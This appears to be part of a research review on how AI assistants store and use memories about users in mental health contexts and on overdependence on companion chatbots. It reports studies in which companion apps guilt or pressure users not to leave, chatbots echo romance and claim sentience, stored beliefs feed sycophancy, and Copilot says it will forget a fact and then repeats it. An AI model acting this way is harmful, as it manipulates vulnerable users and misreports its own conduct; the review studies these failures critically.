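Suppose a woman tells an AI tool in week one, while talking about her school years, that she had anorexia as a teenager and recovered. In week six she opens a new session and asks it for a fasting plan. The model keeps nothing between sessions, so the software has to extract the fact from the first conversation, store it, select it when she asks for the plan, and put it before her request in the model's input.

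Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how models use memories, describe the simplest design, which amounts to

p = [M ; q].

Here M is the list of stored memories, q is the new message, and the semicolon means the software joins them into one text, p, which the model then answers. If M includes the woman's history, the model can suggest that she talk to a doctor first and ask why she wants to fast, since the reason might be a religious holiday or a blood test. If M leaves her history out, nothing in p distinguishes her from any other adult who wants to fast.

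A failure at each step leads to a different bad reply.

| Step | What goes wrong | Reply in week six |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | The software saves "has anorexia" instead of "had" | Treats her as ill now and urges her to get treatment |
| Store | A note that she sees a dietitian stays in the store after the treatment has ended | Tells her to check the plan with a dietitian she no longer has |
| Select | The search finds a note about her sister's wedding and misses the one about anorexia | A fasting plan that ends on the wedding day |
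| Insert and use | The model has the right note but treats the request as a practical task | A sentence of concern, followed by the plan |

If the software saves nothing at all, she gets an ordinary fasting plan.

Extracting facts accurately from conversations is difficult. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, used an LLM to extract individual facts from real people's chatbot histories. Reviewers judged 83.6% of a sample of 244 facts to be faithful to the conversation. The team needed the facts to build simulated users, but a product's memory depends on much the same task.

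Storing a fact with its date or status can prevent some of these errors. *FTA-Mem* (2026), a research design for memory in long conversations, attaches a time label to each note. One example note records that a user feels their friends are too busy to talk to, and labels this a current state. Without the label, a tool might still treat the user as lonely a year later. *FTA-Mem* warns that such errors can persist and shape later replies, especially when the software has inferred an emotion the user never stated.

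### Everything, close matches or a summary

The software can fill M in several ways. One simple way is to insert every memory, so that no relevant fact is missed in a search. Pulipaka and colleagues report that many commercial assistants do roughly this, including a short list of facts about the user in every conversation. But the list grows, and the input for every reply then includes dozens of irrelevant facts.

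Retrieval by similarity inserts only the memories closest to the new message. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software compares two embeddings *a* and *b* with

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The software then takes the top few memories, or all those above a threshold. This works well when a relevant memory resembles the question. But a request for a fasting plan may resemble a note about wanting to fit into a dress more closely than a note about a teenage illness, even though the illness matters far more.

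A summary condenses many conversations into a paragraph or two, which the software can always insert, but it loses detail. "Had some difficulties at school but is doing well" might be a fair summary of the woman's first session, but it would be useless in week six.

Products often combine these methods. Min and colleagues based their test assistant on published accounts of how the large chatbots manage memory. Those accounts describe a lasting store of facts and dated summaries of recent chats.

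### Forgotten and outdated facts

ChatGPT's memory has improved by OpenAI's own measurements. Its factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. In 2026 it still failed roughly one time in six on the first measure and one in four on the second.

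How much a tool remembers can also depend on what the user pays. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), updated in June 2025, says that free users were getting a "lightweight version" of a feature that draws on recent conversations. This version gave them short-term continuity, while paying subscribers got a longer-term understanding. On a free account, ChatGPT might have been unable to recall a week-one remark by week six unless it had also put the remark on its separate list of saved memories.

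Most memory tests check only whether a system can recall a fact, and would miss a reply that also uses an old version of it. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, built a benchmark called Memora to catch this. It simulates ten working people who talk to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. They keep changing what they have said, and about a third of the changes to memory are updates or deletions. Each answer gets the score

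max(0, P − λ(1 − F)),

where P is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, F is the share of the outdated facts that it correctly leaves out, and λ is the outdated facts' share of everything checked. Suppose a question involves three current facts and one outdated one. An answer that includes all four would get full marks for recall, but here it scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Uddin and colleagues tested six systems that store and retrieve memories. When asked to recall stored information, the best system scored 72 out of 100 after a week and 41 after three months, and MemoBase's score fell from 44 to 15. LLMs given as much of the raw conversation as they could hold, instead of stored memories, scored below 28 even after a week.

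Outdated facts became a bigger problem for the memory systems over time. The average penalty for using them, on a total score out of 300, rose from 18.2 points after a week to 29.5 after a quarter. For LLMs given the raw conversations, the penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8, partly because much of the older information, including outdated facts, no longer fitted into the context window.

The researchers also read 25 failed recommendations from the best system for that task, and traced 16 of them to outdated memories. One simulated user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary novels, but the assistant suggested a historical biography. A wrong book does little harm, but a support tool that made the same error could advise someone to call a friend who has died.

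Memora is a severe test, with about 20 sessions a day, and it covers hobbies, budgets and work. All six memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to write their answers. *ES-MemEval* (2026) is closer to emotional support, with 18 users whose state changes over many sessions. It tests whether a system notices that two statements conflict and whether it declines to answer when it has no relevant memory. Both would help a support tool, because someone who says "I'm fine with food now" may have recovered or may be hiding a relapse. Automatically replacing the older note would be as risky as ignoring the new statement.

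### Memories in the wrong conversation

PersistBench tests whether a model lets accurate memories affect its answer when they should not. Each of its 500 cases pairs 4 to 16 memories with a new message. In 200 cases, the memories belong to a different part of the user's life than the message, and in another 200 they include a belief or trait that should not sway a factual answer. The remaining 100 require the model to use a memory, so a model cannot do well by ignoring every memory.

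Another LLM judged the replies. For the first two kinds of case, each model answered each case three times and failed it if any reply misused a memory. The median failure rate among 18 models was 53% for irrelevant memories and nearly 98% for stored beliefs. This table shows the percentage of cases that each of five models failed.

| Model | Irrelevant memory affects the answer | Stored belief sways the answer | Useful memory missed or only partly used |
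|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 100 | 5.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 rarely missed a useful memory, but stored beliefs swayed their answers in every case. Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly all the helpful memories while still keeping most irrelevant ones out of its answers.

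These rates are higher than users would experience because Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, though people then checked that each case was realistic. The rates are higher still because a case counts as a failure if even one of three replies is bad. If every case were equally hard, a 22% chance that each reply is bad would produce a 53% failure rate.

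Memories of education and formative years leaked into answers to health questions more often than any other combination of memory and topic. The model also often applied the user's traits to somebody else. If the woman with a history of anorexia asked how to get a fussy niece to eat, the model might respond as if the niece had an eating disorder.

Storing users' beliefs makes sycophancy worse because the model can agree with something a user said weeks ago. Suppose a user once said that fasting clears her mind. When she later asks a neutral question about whether fasting improves concentration, the model may tell her what she already believes. Such failures dropped substantially when researchers turned the memories off, so the models' ordinary sycophancy doesn't explain all of them.

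Filtering memories by similarity reduced some failures but increased others. When the researchers raised the similarity threshold for retrieval from 0 to 0.6, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0% and those from stored beliefs fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

A less drastic method, having a separate LLM choose the memories, cut failures caused by irrelevant memories from 50% to 31%, but failures to use helpful ones rose from 19% to 27%. It made almost no difference to failures involving stored beliefs, perhaps because a belief about fasting is relevant to a question about fasting. The model needs to take the belief into account without treating it as evidence.

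Instructions to the model involved a similar trade-off. Telling it to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced both harmful and helpful uses of them. The instruction that achieved the best balance told the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. An automated process had refined this instruction using examples of failures.

A blanket rule against mixing subjects would be dangerous in a support tool. The illness the woman mentioned in a conversation about school should affect the answer to a question about diet. PersistBench does not count such relevant connections as failures, but a filter that sorts memories by subject could easily block them.

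### Advice at the wrong time after a crisis

A tool can also remember the right fact but use it at the wrong moment. Min and colleagues studied this problem in the months after a user's mental health crisis. They recruited people who had used a general-purpose assistant for at least six months and were willing to donate their chat histories, and based their simulated users on 22 of them. They varied each simulated user's tone and knowledge of health to produce 1,584 versions.

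Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant that ran on Google's Gemma 4-31B and had a memory store. In one condition, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety after 30 sessions of everyday conversation, and never mentioned it again. In another, the user had the same kind of crisis but brought it up again one to three times, and recovered, made no progress, wavered between hope and despair, or claimed to be fine while showing signs of distress. A third condition had no crisis. There were 14,256 simulations in total.

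With three mental health professionals, the team developed a way of judging whether advice fits the user's stage of recovery. A user in acute danger needs help to calm down and stay safe. Someone who is open to next steps can start to connect with ongoing support, and someone who is rebuilding a routine can plan for the long term. Advice is premature if it runs ahead of the user and lagging if it stays behind. The rates are

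premature rate = premature replies / all replies that give advice,

lagging rate = lagging replies / advice given once the user is ready for next steps.

The assistant gave premature advice more often when users never returned to the crisis (20.8% of its advice) than when they did (14.9%). Premature advice was most common with users who had stalled (18.4%, compared with 10.1% for those who were recovering). People who are stuck may therefore be the most likely to hear about long-term plans they cannot yet face.

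The researchers compared the assistant's replies after a crisis with its replies in calm stretches of the same conversations, to check whether it gave premature advice all the time. Premature advice made up 7.4% of the advice after a crisis and 2.3% of the advice in calm stretches, and the difference held for all 22 underlying users. A reviewer reading one reply at a time would probably miss this fault, because advice to find a therapist and build a routine is sound in itself.

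The team also checked whole sessions for what the assistant left out. About 69% of sessions after a crisis included at least one thing the clinicians recommended, and only 1.8% included something unproductive. The assistant would score well on a conventional safety test, but many sessions lacked support that the clinicians expected, as this table of percentages shows.

| Crisis | Lagging advice, crisis not mentioned again | Lagging advice, user returns to crisis | Expected support missing, crisis not mentioned again | Expected support missing, user returns to crisis |
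|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 25.9 | 20.5 | 59.3 | 30.8 |
| Self-harm | 19.0 | 16.7 | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| Anxiety | 41.6 | 25.8 | 82.7 | 66.8 |

The assistant most often failed to follow up or to help plan the next steps. When the user brought the crisis up, expected support was missing clearly less often. Lagging advice was also less common, but those falls could be due to chance. The assistant had a memory of the crisis in both conditions, but much of the burden of using it fell on the user.

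In some of the cases without follow-up, a real user may have wanted none. A person who spends the next month asking about recipes may have recovered, may be avoiding the subject or may be getting help elsewhere. Min and colleagues leave open whether an assistant should raise a past crisis unprompted, since a check-in might reduce the risk of relapse or be an unwelcome reminder. They say their findings are not a reason to intervene more by default. Once the danger has passed, the tool could ask whether the user would like it to check in later.

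The study didn't test the assistant without memory, so it cannot show whether memory made the timing of its help better or worse. It also tested only one assistant, with simulated users and LLM judges. It does show that storing a crisis in memory doesn't ensure well-timed help afterwards.

### More structured memories

A memory designed for therapy can record more useful things than a general summary does. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MACBT*, describe a tool that helps clinicians deliver cognitive behavioural therapy. It tracks cognitive distortions, which are habitual errors of thinking such as seeing one failed exam as total failure. For each distortion, it stores what the patient said, how severe the distortion was and which techniques helped. It then ranks the distortions by

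P = αr + βf + γs,

where r, f and s measure how recent, frequent and severe each one is, and α, β and γ are weights. The next session focuses on the distortion with the highest P.

The researchers ran 30 three-session tests with simulated patients. GPT-4 scored the results from 0 to 3 for continuity between sessions, progress in treatment and personalisation. This table gives two of those scores and the overall mean.

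| Memory | Continuity | Progress | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Generic summary | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| Structured, one session only | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.72 |
| Structured, across sessions | 2.38 | 2.27 | 2.29 |

The generic summary produced about 43% of the full system's improvement. Removing the record of which techniques had worked lowered the personalisation score from 2.21 to 1.81, which suggests that the record was useful in itself.

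The scores favour memory because a system can hardly show continuity without it. The quality of individual sessions rose much less, from 1.83 with no memory to 2.06 with the full system. Three sessions are also too few for many facts to become outdated, and no real patient or clinician took part. A clinician reads the tool's suggestions before acting on them, a protection that consumer products lack.

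OpenAI has built a narrower kind of structured memory for dangerous situations. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has been able to carry short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which OpenAI calls safety summaries, from one conversation to another. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern, not for general personalisation.

In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases where the risk emerged over several conversations. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. OpenAI says the work currently focuses on self-harm and harm to others, so the notes might not cover a teenager's eating disorder.

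*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a different sort of memory with real people. Every other day for four weeks, 60 adults from a university community talked to a chatbot about everyday stress. The chatbot remembered summaries of its earlier conversations with each participant. For half of them, it also had a memory built from smart-ring data on sleep, heart rate and activity.

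The ring's memory had three layers. The lowest stored about 160 measurements a day, which the chatbot never received directly. The middle layer compared each day with the person's own average, and the top layer turned the differences into a cautious description, for example that the person seemed less rested than usual.

On a 40-point scale, average stress fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group, but the difference between these drops could be due to chance. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the ring group started with slightly more stress, so it had more room to improve. More people in the ring group praised the chatbot's tailored responses (44% against 14%), but the two groups rated its recommendations about equally. People with a clinical mental health diagnosis could not take part, so the results may not apply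 to those who are most ill.

About a quarter of each group still complained that the chatbot forgot earlier conversations. The session records support this complaint, since in the group without rings the chatbot recalled an earlier technique in 2.1% of sessions and an earlier event in 0.5%. When one participant asked what they had discussed about their father, the chatbot could give only a vague answer. A generic summary therefore failed real users much as it failed Jiang and colleagues' simulated patients.

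Precise data also caused problems. Nearly half of the ring group reported faults in the sensor or tracking, and one participant said the chatbot insisted they had slept badly when they had slept well. Shimgekar and colleagues advise designers to present remembered data as a question and let the user's account override the data. The same approach would suit the fasting request. The chatbot could give the user a chance to correct an old or mistaken note by asking, "You once mentioned a difficult time with food. Is that still something to be careful about?"

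### Seeing, correcting and deleting memories

Users can correct a memory only if they can find it. ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, while the details it draws from past chats change over time. According to an OpenAI help page, neither turning off saved memory nor deleting a chat removes the memories already saved. If the woman deletes her conversation from week one because she regrets mentioning anorexia, the note about it may remain.

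Deleting the note may not remove the information either. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) tested ways of removing information from several assistants. In one example, a user deleted a sensitive fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked the chatbot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, then mentioned it in the next exchange because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, users could delete individual messages, but the information remained in Gemini's replies based on them.

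Such traces can be hard to recognise. Suppose the tool answered a question about breakfast in week two with "since mealtimes have been hard for you, start small". The reply doesn't mention anorexia, so a search for the word would miss it, but the model could still infer a good deal from it. Ohrimenko therefore defines everything that depends on a message m as

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ that the model wrote with m in its input.

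Deleting a message also means deleting every reply the model wrote with that message in its input, every later reply based on those, and so on. If the software always includes the latest messages in the input, this can erase the rest of the conversation. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model at most five earlier messages that resemble the new one. It records which messages went into each reply, so it can trace what to delete.

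In a test with 100 invented people, Ohrimenko asked chatbots to delete a fact and then asked about it. A chatbot with ordinary memory still answered correctly 96% of the time with one small OpenAI model and 98.5% with another. With DeLLM, both models answered correctly 2.5% of the time, close to what a model with no memory could guess. DeLLM still answered every question about the facts it was supposed to keep.

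Deleting everything that resembled the unwanted fact worked much worse. To match DeLLM's deletion rate, this method had to remove so many other messages that the chatbot could answer only 25.8% of the questions about facts the user wanted to keep.

DeLLM tracks how replies depend on messages but not how a user's messages relate to each other, so it could delete "I had anorexia" and keep "I still hate being weighed". Giving the model fewer messages also reduced accuracy in a test of recalling long conversations, from 84% to 79% with one model and from 76% to 69% with the other.

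Deleting information from summaries is harder still, because one paragraph may draw on fifty conversations. Ohrimenko suggests recording each summary's sources and, when one is deleted, rewriting the summary from the rest. Corrections would require the same rewriting, or an outdated summary could reintroduce the old version of a fact.

Memories that are more useful for therapy could also reveal more if they leaked. A list of someone's distorted beliefs, ranked by severity, is more sensitive than most chat logs. Jiang and colleagues call for encryption, strict access controls and limits on how long tools keep such records. Shimgekar and colleagues add that a tool should collect only the data it uses. Their own chatbot received temperature readings from the ring but never mentioned them.

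Users also need to know that a memory exists. *FTA-Mem* recommends that emotional support tools tell users clearly when long-term memory is on. OpenAI's announcement of safety summaries does not explain whether users can read or delete them. One reason to limit users' control is that someone at risk might delete a note that could protect them. But a person who can't see a mistaken note about suicide can't correct it, and may not understand why the tool has become so cautious.

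### How much to remember

When a tool remembers past conversations, people don't have to explain a bereavement or a diagnosis every time they open the app. Memory also encourages them to say more, as Shimgekar and colleagues note from earlier research on public-health chatbots. Saying more can lead to better support, but it also gives the tool more information to misuse. A shared past also helps make a companion feel like a particular person, so better memory could deepen attachment as well as make the advice more useful. None of the tests described here measured attachment.

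A company can keep some kinds of information longer than others. A health risk that could make ordinary advice dangerous is worth remembering for longer than a passing mood, and the tool could ask the user to confirm it from time to time. Intimate details that only make the AI character seem closer are less necessary and could expire unless the user chooses to keep them. Companion apps have a commercial reason to keep such details, since users value a character that remembers small things about them.

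In the fasting example, it is safest for the tool to ask in week one whether the user would like it to remember her history so that it can be careful about food and dieting. If she says no, it should respect that, even though it will have less information in week six. It can still ask anyone who wants a fasting plan why they want to fast and whether they have ever had an eating disorder. She might not answer truthfully, but these questions don't depend on stored memory and would also protect first-time users.

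## Overdependence: how it forms, what the evidence shows and what reduces it

A companion chatbot that remembers its user well may also be harder to give up. Many people use these tools every day without harm, so it is hard to tell when a comforting habit has become overdependence and whether the chatbot caused it. In trials, changing a chatbot's manner made people more attached to it within a month. It is much less certain how often attachment turns into overdependence.

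### Heavy use, attachment and overdependence

A man who talks to a companion app for two hours a night while his wife works late is a heavy user. If he misses the character when the app is down, he is also attached to it. If he stays up until four talking to it, arrives late for work and has tried and failed to cut down, he is overdependent. Someone else may be deeply attached to a character but talk to it for only ten minutes each Sunday.

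| | A question that would measure it | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | How many minutes a day do you use it? | Whether the time replaces anything important |
| Attachment | Would you be sad if it disappeared? | Whether the bond does any harm |
| Overdependence | Have you tried to cut down and failed? Have you lost sleep or friends over it? | Whether the trouble began before the chatbot |

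Existing questionnaires often confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance or closeness. Diel and colleagues found that researchers either adapt scales for addiction to smartphones, social media or the internet, or write their own. Some scales count emotional need and practical reliance together, so a programmer who can't work without an AI assistant may score much like someone who can't sleep without a companion chatbot. Others measure closeness to the chatbot but not loss of control. No scale in the review had been validated for measuring symptoms such as craving and withdrawal specifically in emotional relationships with chatbots.

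A high dependence score can even accompany healthy behaviour. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed students three times and found that those with higher scores were less likely to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings. The scale covered insecurity without AI, the need for AI's reassurance, fear of being replaced and pressure to compete. Students who agreed with these items may have been using AI to do difficult work rather than avoid it.

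Estimates of how common overdependence is vary widely with the measure used. Diel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The first figure is about 500 times the second, but neither counts people who meet the definition of overdependence. The survey included mild cases, and OpenAI used its own classifiers, which can't detect whether a user has stopped seeing friends.

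Such classifiers also have little to detect in many cases. Morrin points out that compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people can develop without the chatbot producing any unsafe text.

### How the habit forms

Relief is a likely starting point for overdependence, as it is when someone with OCD seeks reassurance. A user who feels anxious at midnight, when friends may not answer as quickly, gets a kind reply within seconds, feels better and is more likely to write again. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement.

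Participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of risks in AI companionship, described becoming dependent after they disclosed their problems and received support. For someone who fears abandonment, that support can make the fear worse. Weilnhammer and colleagues give the example of a user who asks, "Do you really care about me?" The chatbot replies with strong reassurance, the user relies on it more, and the need for reassurance grows. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially badly with simulated users who wanted to become dependent.

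A chatbot that constantly agrees with people can make talking to others seem to take more effort. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 592 adults discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same situation, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations, but they appeared after a single conversation.

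A chatbot that uses human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotions and stories about its own life, encourages people to treat it as a friend. It can then seem to need the user, as Replika did when it spoke of being lonely, and leaving it can start to feel unkind.

Time spent with a chatbot may also mean less practice with people. Someone who argues only with an agreeable chatbot doesn't have to apologise or compromise, and may find it harder to do so when a real friend is annoyed. This is the least tested part of the mechanism, because the trials measured participants' contact with people and their satisfaction with it, but not their social skills.

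### Apps that discourage goodbyes

A goodbye is a clear signal that an engaged user is about to leave, and some companion apps respond by trying to prolong the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three sets of real chats. In very long conversations, the share could exceed half.

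The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user on six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers judged whether the apps' replies, 200 from each, were manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. They found none in the replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

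The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the character would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for or described the character physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The software gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. This table shows their average behaviour after the reply.

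| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds before leaving | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than the plain goodbye did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, and enjoyment explained none of the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people said again that they wanted to leave, and more than 40% were polite about it.

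Staying an extra minute with a chatbot isn't overdependence, and these participants had only just started talking to the character. The neediest reply kept them chatting for the shortest time of the five tactics, and guilt didn't measurably affect how long they stayed. Guilt could matter more to someone who has talked to the same character for a year, as Laestadius and colleagues' study of Replika users suggests. In a further experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses them to prolong chats may lose customers.

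The audit doesn't show that the companies wrote these replies on purpose. A model could learn clinging behaviour from romantic fiction, and users create many of the characters on some of these apps. But Flourish's result shows that a company can avoid the behaviour. A company that earns money from longer sessions has little reason to check for it.

### Romantic messages and longer conversations

Transcripts from people who reported serious harm show a similar link between intimacy and conversation length. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,761 conversations from 19 users, the same collection that DelusionEval drew on. Conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot overstated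 its abilities or claimed to be sentient also predicted longer conversations.

Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest at some point, and the chatbots encouraged it. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same in its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people may have become romantic on evenings when they already planned to talk for hours. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying how warmly a chatbot responds.

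### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial of chatbot dependence is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

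Participants rated their loneliness, how much they socialised with people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot and their problematic use of it. In simplified form, the analysis estimates

final score = *a* + *b* × starting score + *c* × assigned condition + *d* × daily use.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to conditions, so a reliable *c* would show that the condition caused a difference. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so *d* shows only that use and outcome are correlated.

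The randomised comparison detected no significant effect of the mode or type of conversation on any of the four outcomes. An earlier version of the paper described advantages for the engaging voice, but the revised version does not support that conclusion. A warm voice and personal topics may still have effects that were too small for the trial to detect or that take longer than a month to appear.

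People who chose to use the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or saw it as a potential friend, also tended to be more dependent.

This doesn't prove that heavy use harms people. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and use the chatbot more because of the breakup. The starting score can't account for that, because the researchers measured it before the breakup. The analysis also can't show whether the chatbot helped or hurt people overall, because every group used one. Participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start, but very lonely people often become less lonely over a month even without a chatbot.

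### Changing how much the chatbot seeks a relationship

A later British trial changed the chatbot's behaviour more directly and did find effects on attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 talked to it once.

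An LLM represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers identified a direction *v* in these numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added some multiple of it to the model's internal state *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*.

With λ = 1, the chatbot was very warm, talked about itself and claimed human experiences. With λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and with λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Changing λ let the researchers vary one trait in steps, as a drug trial varies the dose.

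The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Except where noted, the figures are points on a 100-point scale.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
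| Emotional health after a month | No difference |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

The relationship-seeking chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, people became sadder when conversations ended, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking", which also happens in addiction, when people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

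For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers estimate that one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of an avoidant one. They estimate one more for every 11 who discussed emotional subjects with a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of politics with an avoidant one.

These people were not necessarily overdependent. The "wanting" score measures how sad they felt when a conversation ended, and they talked for at most ten minutes a day because the researchers told them to. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment without improving wellbeing. It did not measure whether the attachment would later lead someone to lose sleep or friends.

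The effect also peaked at λ = 0.5 and fell at λ = 1, where the chatbot's enthusiasm seems to have put people off. A company could therefore increase users' attachment to an extremely gushing companion by toning it down slightly. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, closer to the peak than to the avoidant end.

### Newer trials of everyday use

In their longest study, which ran for three weeks in 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues isolated the effect of a chatbot agreeing with its users. They assigned 1,364 adults to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. By the end, people assigned the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family.

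They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent just as much time with other people but seemed to find it less rewarding. The researchers had chosen situations in which the user was considering something unwise, so the chatbot's agreement would matter more than in an ordinary chat.

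In another 2026 trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for 14 days and others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' accounts for lapses.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, about enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. They also reported more in-person contact and more social support, and they didn't work any less. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The group's general mood and wellbeing did not change significantly.

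Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and practical questions, and only 3.2% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some of those who stopped using it turned to relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary requests for help keep relationships going and that AI removes the need to ask. If they are right, a person can lose some human contact by using a chatbot without feeling attached to it.

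Participants knew which group they were in, so those who expected a break from technology to do them good may have answered accordingly. Only 74% of the one-day group finished the trial, compared with 86% of the two-week group. The trial also left out anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, a group that probably includes the most dependent users.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of this size could have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, but its results are a reason not to treat every daily habit as an addiction.

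### Which comes first

Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time, which helps to show whether distress or dependence comes first. Diel and colleagues describe a study in which Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. With two surveys, researchers can test whether distress at the first predicts dependence at the second among people who started with the same level of dependence. They can also test whether dependence at the first predicts distress at the second among people who started with the same level of distress.

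Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Distressed teenagers' use of AI to escape their problems accounted for much of the link. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*, which appears to describe the same study, adds that they also used it for social contact.

This supports the view that overdependence is often a way of coping with an existing problem, but two surveys can't rule out that chatbot use also worsens mental health. They could miss a low mood that lasted only a week between them, or harm that took years to appear. Trouble at home might also cause the anxiety first and the chatbot use later, without either affecting the other. The study measured dependence on AI in general, so its findings may not apply to teenagers in love with a companion chatbot. Longitudinal evidence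 on adolescents is especially limited, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of the field.

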